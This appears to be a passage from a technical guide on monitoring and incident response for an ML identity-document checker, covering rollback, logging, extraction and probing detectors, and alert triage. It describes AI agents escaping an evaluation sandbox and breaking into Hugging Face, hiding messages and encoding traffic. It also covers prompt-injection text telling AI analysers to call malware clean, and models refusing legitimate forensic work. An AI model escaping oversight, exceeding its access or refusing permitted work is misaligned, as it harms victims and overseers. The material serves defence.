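### Who acts, and when to roll back, retrain or wait

An alarm is useful only if someone has the job of responding to it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) finds that monitoring depends on clear responsibilities, escalation procedures and the ability to act, as well as on accurate detectors. An interview study of hospitals, *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, uses the term "responsibility vacuum" for cases where nobody clearly has that job. Before release, the company should decide who responds to alarms and which thresholds trigger them. The EU's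 monitoring duty would also require this for a high-risk system.

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends one threshold for a warning and another for stopping. For the document checker, the monthly audit could trigger a warning when its one-sided test finds that the detection rate has fallen below 95%, and a stop when the measured rate is below 90%. When a stop is triggered, the person on call sends every document to human reviewers or suspends new accounts, without waiting for a meeting. The table gives invented rules for the more common cases.

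| What the monitoring shows | Who decides | Response |
|---|---|---|
| More blurred or badly cropped photographs after an app update | Head of app development | Withdraw or repair the update; leave the model alone |
| Inputs have changed, but audits show steady accuracy | Machine learning engineer on duty | Wait, and repeat the audit within a week |
| Accuracy fell after a new model version | Head of machine learning | Roll back to the previous version |
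| Accuracy fell for one document type, with no recent release | Head of machine learning | Send that type to human reviewers; then retrain |
| Forgeries of an unknown kind are passing | Head of security | Treat it as a possible attack |

Rolling back is quick but helps only if the older version does better on current photographs, which the engineers can check by running both versions on the latest audit sample. An older model was not trained on the redesigned passport either, so rolling back would not fix errors on it and may reintroduce weaknesses that a later version fixed. Since the release job accepts only one approved manifest, someone has to approve the older one again, and the team should rehearse this before a rollback is urgent.

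Retraining takes longer and can make things worse. *High Time for Pathology AI* and *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for heart imaging, both advise finding the cause first. *PRIME 2.0* adds that developers should repeat every test they ran before the first release. These are expert recommendations, and neither source measures whether following them prevents harm. The reasoning is still sound, because retraining a model on badly cropped photographs would adapt it to a fault that an engineer could have removed.

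In the new passport case, the number of flags jumps on a Monday. The engineer on duty finds no recent release and no rise in missing data, but sees that nearly all the extra flags come from one country. Reviewers check 50 of them and find 49 genuine. The head of machine learning sends that country's new passports to human reviewers. At one minute each, the reviews take about 17 hours a day.

After a week the company has 7,000 photographs of the new design, but at the usual rate only about 14 of them show altered documents. A model retrained on these photographs might learn to treat every passport of the new design as genuine, including forgeries. The engineers therefore have to make altered specimens of the new passport before they retrain the model, and human reviewers continue to check passports of the new design until the new model has passed the full test plan.

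## Detecting attacks in operation and responding to them

A forger who probes the document checker leaves traces, such as twenty photographs that differ by a few colour values. An intruder on the server also leaves traces, perhaps by making the server read a key it has never needed. The company can act on these traces only if it records them and someone looks at them in time.

### What to log

| Level | What to record | Attacks that show | Privacy cost |
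|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Time, account, fingerprint of the photograph, verdict, score, hash of the model | Small changes to one forgery; copying of the model | High if the log keeps the photographs, which are identity papers |
| Accounts | Logins, new access keys, network addresses, number of queries | Stolen logins; many accounts run by one person | Moderate, because the log shows who applied to which bank and when |
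| Machines | Programs started, keys read, network connections, refused requests, changes to the registry | Code run through a flaw in the image decoder; a swapped model; data theft | Low, though file names and error messages can contain personal details |

The company needs all three levels. A forger who sends photographs through a bank's sign-up page causes no unusual events on the server, and an intruder who gets in through a compromised package may never send a photograph. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach recommends recording model actions, logins and network events with timestamps from one clock, so that investigators can put them in order.

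Logs are also a target for attackers. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to the company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer records they read were operational data about searches. The document checker's query log should therefore hold a fingerprint of each photograph instead of the photograph itself. Investigators then can't see what an old forgery looked like, so a reasonable compromise is to keep the photographs from flagged accounts for 30 days.

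The server does the same few things all day, so its engineers can list the programs it starts and the addresses it contacts, and raise an alarm at anything else, much as MOAT does with model files. A list of known bad addresses would help less because, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents communicated through public services with excellent reputations. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, says its existing rules watch for the types of behaviour in this intrusion, but that claim doesn't cover how many false alarms the rules produce.

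SANS, a security training organisation, recommends planting decoys such as fake access keys. No legitimate program should use a fake key, so almost any use of one deserves an immediate response.

### Comparing a user's queries with normal traffic

An attacker who wants to copy a model needs its answers to many queries, and often uses artificial images as queries. PRADA, a detector that Juuti, Szyller and colleagues published in 2019, measures the distance from each new query to the nearest earlier query from the same user that the model classified the same way. For ordinary photographs, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Artificial images tend to produce many distances of nearly the same size, so the distribution no longer fits that curve. PRADA raises an alarm when the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 for a bell curve, falls below a set level.

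Another check counts each account's borderline scores, because photographs near the line between genuine and altered are the most useful for training a copy of the model. If 2% of ordinary photographs score between 0.4 and 0.6, an honest account with 100 queries should have about two such scores, and the chance of nine or more is about 0.02%. This calculation assumes that honest accounts are alike, but a bank branch with a poor scanner might send borderline photographs every day.

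In its developers' tests, PRADA caught every extraction attack known at the time without a false alarm. But both checks need a long series of queries from one account, so a thief with many accounts can try to avoid detection by sending a few queries from each. A thief with a large collection of real document photographs can also try to avoid it by sending those instead of artificial images.

### Looking for near-identical photographs

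A forger who can only query the API has to change a photograph slightly, check the result and try again. Blacklight, which Li, Shan and colleagues presented in 2022, looks for these series of similar queries.

1. Round every colour value down to a multiple of 50, so that most small changes disappear.
2. Hash each run of 20 neighbouring values together with a secret number.
3. Keep the 50 smallest hashes as the photograph's fingerprint.
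4. Compare the fingerprint with those of recent photographs, and flag the new one if it shares more than a few hashes with any of them.

If the forger raises every colour value by four levels, about 4 in 50 of the values, or 8%, round to a different multiple. The probability that a run of 20 values stays the same is 0.92^20, or about 19%, so the two fingerprints share about nine of their 50 hashes. Unrelated photographs should share almost none, although large white areas can cause matches.

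The comparison covers all accounts, so opening a new one for each attempt doesn't help the forger. The fingerprints also protect privacy fairly well, because a thief without the secret number can't test whether a particular passport is among them. Photographing the same passport twice will rarely cause an alarm, since moving the phone shifts the whole picture. Uploading the same file twice will cause one, so the engineers should ignore exact copies.

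Blacklight detected all eight attacks in its developers' tests, often after a handful of queries. A year later, in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023), Feng, Hooda and colleagues adapted attacks to evade such detectors. This raised the attacks' success rate from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets.

The detector is still worth using because it is cheap to run and stops forgers who use published tools unchanged, but it shouldn't count towards the pass mark in the test plan. When it flags a photograph, the company should send the document to a human reviewer without explaining why, because a forger could learn from an error message which changes to avoid.

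### Bulk copying through many accounts

Providers of large language models have reported copying on a much larger scale. These reports come from the companies themselves, which have a commercial interest in the subject. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to train their own models. It says it identified the companies from network addresses, details of the requests and information from other firms. Its response included adding detectors, tightening checks on some types of account and sharing its findings with other providers. Google reported a smaller campaign the same month, with more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying the reasoning of its model Gemini, and said its systems detected it in real time.

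Anthropic's figures give an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest user could also reach. A limit on each account would probably have missed much of the copying. Copying is easier to find by looking for things the accounts share, such as network addresses, payment cards or active hours. A rival who wanted 50,000 answers from the document checker could spread them over 2,500 accounts with 20 queries each, and none of those accounts would look unusual on its own.

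### How many false alarms the staff can handle

Suppose 50,000 accounts use the document checker in a day, five of them belong to attackers, and the staff can examine 20 accounts a day. If the detectors catch all five attackers, there is room for 15 false alarms among the 49,995 honest accounts. That is a false-positive rate of 0.03%. In general, with N accounts, A attackers, a detection rate d and room for C examinations, the highest affordable false-positive rate is

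(C − d × A) / (N − A).

A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 500 honest accounts. If the staff picked 20 of the 505 flagged accounts at random each day, they would find an attacker on about one day in five. They should therefore start with the highest-scoring accounts and record each account they clear, so that they don't review it again the next day for the same reason.

Requiring two detectors to agree also reduces false alarms. If each flags 1% of honest accounts and 90% of attackers, and their errors are independent, together they flag only five honest accounts a day but miss about one attacker in five. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a bank employee testing a new scanner could easily set off both. The company therefore has to measure the combined rate. By the rule of three, it needs 10,000 honest accounts without a false alarm to show that the rate is below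 0.03%.

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort security alerts before people see them. If such a model discarded 90% of the document checker's false alarms and 5% of the real ones, the company could handle about 150 false alarms a day from the checker, a rate of 0.3%. But the model would read text that attackers can influence, such as file names. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* describes a malware sample from June 2025 that contained an instruction for any AI system analysing it to report the file as clean. The security company Check Point tried two models, and both ignored the instruction. In a later test of seven models by Cloudflare, subtle deception worked, but more than a thousand planted comments made some of the models suspicious again.

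Letting the model respond to alerts on its own is riskier. Tech Trenches cites OpenSec, a February 2026 test in which AI agents handled security incidents while attackers planted misleading instructions. GPT-5.2 took containment measures in every case, with a false-positive rate of 82.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 62.5% of cases, with a false-positive rate of 45%. Both models are now old, but the company would do well to limit automatic responses to steps that a person can reverse quickly. For example, a program can send an account's documents to human reviewers, but a person should decide whether to shut down the API.

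### What Hugging Face noticed in July 2026

At Hugging Face, the detectors picked up an intrusion, but the alarm didn't reach anyone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that its models escaped an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face believes they were looking for the test's solutions. The models reached Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday, 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday, 13 July. Dubach puts their time inside at about two and a half days.

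Hugging Face discovered the intrusion when the language model that sorts its alerts connected several signals, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Accounts differ on why the discovery took so long. noze, summarising the company's technical report *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), writes that several tools produced signals but nobody combined them or raised their priority during the attack. Tech Trenches writes that the system did combine them but failed to alert the team on call. In both versions, the company had the evidence during the attack but nobody acted on it. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

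SANS adds that each of the agents' early probes fell below the level at which staff would investigate. The document checker's engineers can handle such probes as they would a slow loss of accuracy, by adding up weak signals from one machine or account until the total triggers an alarm. Refused requests should count heavily, because a correctly configured service rarely requests keys it isn't allowed to have. According to Dubach, Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations on its stores of credentials and keys.

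To contain the intrusion, Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. It also tightened the rules on what may run on its clusters. The agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test, read an internal database and gained permission to change source code. The company found no unauthorised changes, and its published packages matched their expected hashes. Dubach rightly warns that such findings cover only what the investigators examined.

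The investigators had to reconstruct about 17,600 actions. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had encoded their traffic. SANS says the logs were also full of misleading material, including test code that looked like malware. Hugging Face first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models for the analysis, but they refused much of the work (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. It advises others to have such a model ready before an incident. The document checker's team should test its model on a rehearsed attack.

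### What OpenAI missed

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop its agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. According to OpenAI's technical report, around 26 May an internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet against the rules. Three alerts followed.

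| Alert | What it showed | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A program was scanning the research network | Traced it to the evaluation and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An internal software store had failed, and someone had gained administrator access to it | Took the store offline, kept its data, revoked the agents' credentials and restricted access; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
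| 19 July | Machine accounts were making unusual requests | Stopped the evaluation and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents got out again on 8 July, one day after the evaluations resumed. Staff had repaired the software store, but the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood that the agents were using it to exchange messages. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. The alert on 19 July came from separate activity inside OpenAI's own network, so the outgoing attack never set off an alarm that led OpenAI to discover it.

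OpenAI later ran the automatic review system from its commercial products on some of the agents' recorded work, and the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging, but a test on known attacks can't show how many harmless runs the system would flag. The company now plans closer monitoring and a centralised process for handling incidents.

Most of this history comes from OpenAI's own account. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. All three alerts fall outside those dates.

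Many victims may notice less than Hugging Face did. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three in which a model had broken into a real organisation, and two of the organisations hadn't noticed.

### The order of the response

Suppose an alarm shows that the document checker's server has started an unknown program. The company can respond in this order.

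1. Isolate the server. Disconnect it from the network but leave it switched on, since the intruder's program may exist only in memory. Human reviewers take over the incoming documents.

2. Preserve the logs. Copy the memory, disks and records to storage that ordinary accounts can't change, before anyone starts repairs. Evidence may also exist elsewhere: Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion partly from logs that it retrieved from an outside machine the agents had used.

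3. Revoke credentials. Replace every key the server could reach, including those that don't appear in the logs. This applies to signing keys too. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI found signing-key material left over from earlier activity and used it to create new administrator credentials. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends short-lived credentials.

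4. Verify the signatures in the model registry from a clean machine. If the intruder could have reached the signing process, the engineers should also compare the files with hashes from a copy that was offline at the time.

5. Restore a known model. Rebuild the server and install the last version that someone approved before the earliest sign of the intrusion. The backup has to be out of the intruder's reach. The security company Sysdig found ransomware in July that targeted trained models, which may have no backup copies, as Fortune (2026) reports. The document checker's model takes up 45 megabytes, so there is no excuse for not having several copies.

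6. Check the training data. Stop all retraining, compare the dataset with its recorded hashes and review every change since the earliest sign of the intrusion.

7. Inform the banks and, where necessary, the applicants. The notice should separate what the company has confirmed from what it suspects, and tell banks which keys to replace. After an earlier breach, Hugging Face revoked tokens and notified the affected users, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*. In July it published a first notice within days and corrected details later.

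Informing people comes last because the earlier steps provide the facts, but the law may require the company to do so before it finishes those steps. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation normally has 72 hours from learning of a personal data breach to report it to the authorities. A company that processes data on a bank's behalf must tell the bank about a breach without undue delay.

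Nobody should put the server back into service until the team can explain what the intruder did and how.

### When the suspect is a file, an account or a stolen app

The full sequence suits an intruder on the server. Other cases call for a different start.

| Suspect | First steps | Next steps | What can usually wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model file | Stop releases, isolate every machine that loaded the file and switch to the last known model | Save the logs, revoke those machines' credentials, verify the rest of the registry and examine the file in a sandbox | Checking the training data, unless the file came from the company's own training job |
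| Account | Send its documents to human reviewers and save its queries | Revoke its access keys, search for linked accounts and recheck documents that passed | Verifying the registry and restoring a model |
| Stolen app | Revoke any keys in the app and send doubtful documents to human reviewers | Test forgeries made with the stolen model against the server, then replace the server's model if they pass | Isolating the server, unless its logs also show an intrusion |

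Staff should gather evidence on a suspicious account before blocking it, because a forger who loses access will open another. Suppose the fingerprint detector flags an account that has sent 11 versions of one passport. The staff leave it open for now, but a person checks every verdict before it goes out. They find six more accounts that used the same phone, and two of these have already had documents accepted. The company needs to tell the banks about those two immediately, before anyone moves money. If it has retrained models on photographs from the seven accounts, the engineers also have to remove the photographs from the training data and test those models.

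The company can't isolate a stolen app, because the thief's copy works without a connection. If the app contains the server's model, forgers can practise offline without being detected by query monitoring, and releasing a new version won't remove the thief's copy. The engineers have to repeat the adversarial test with the stolen parameters and train a replacement that catches the resulting forgeries. Until the replacement passes, the company has to use human reviewers or the passport's chip to verify passports. If the app contains only the small model that detects blur and glare, the company can replace the app's keys and carry on.
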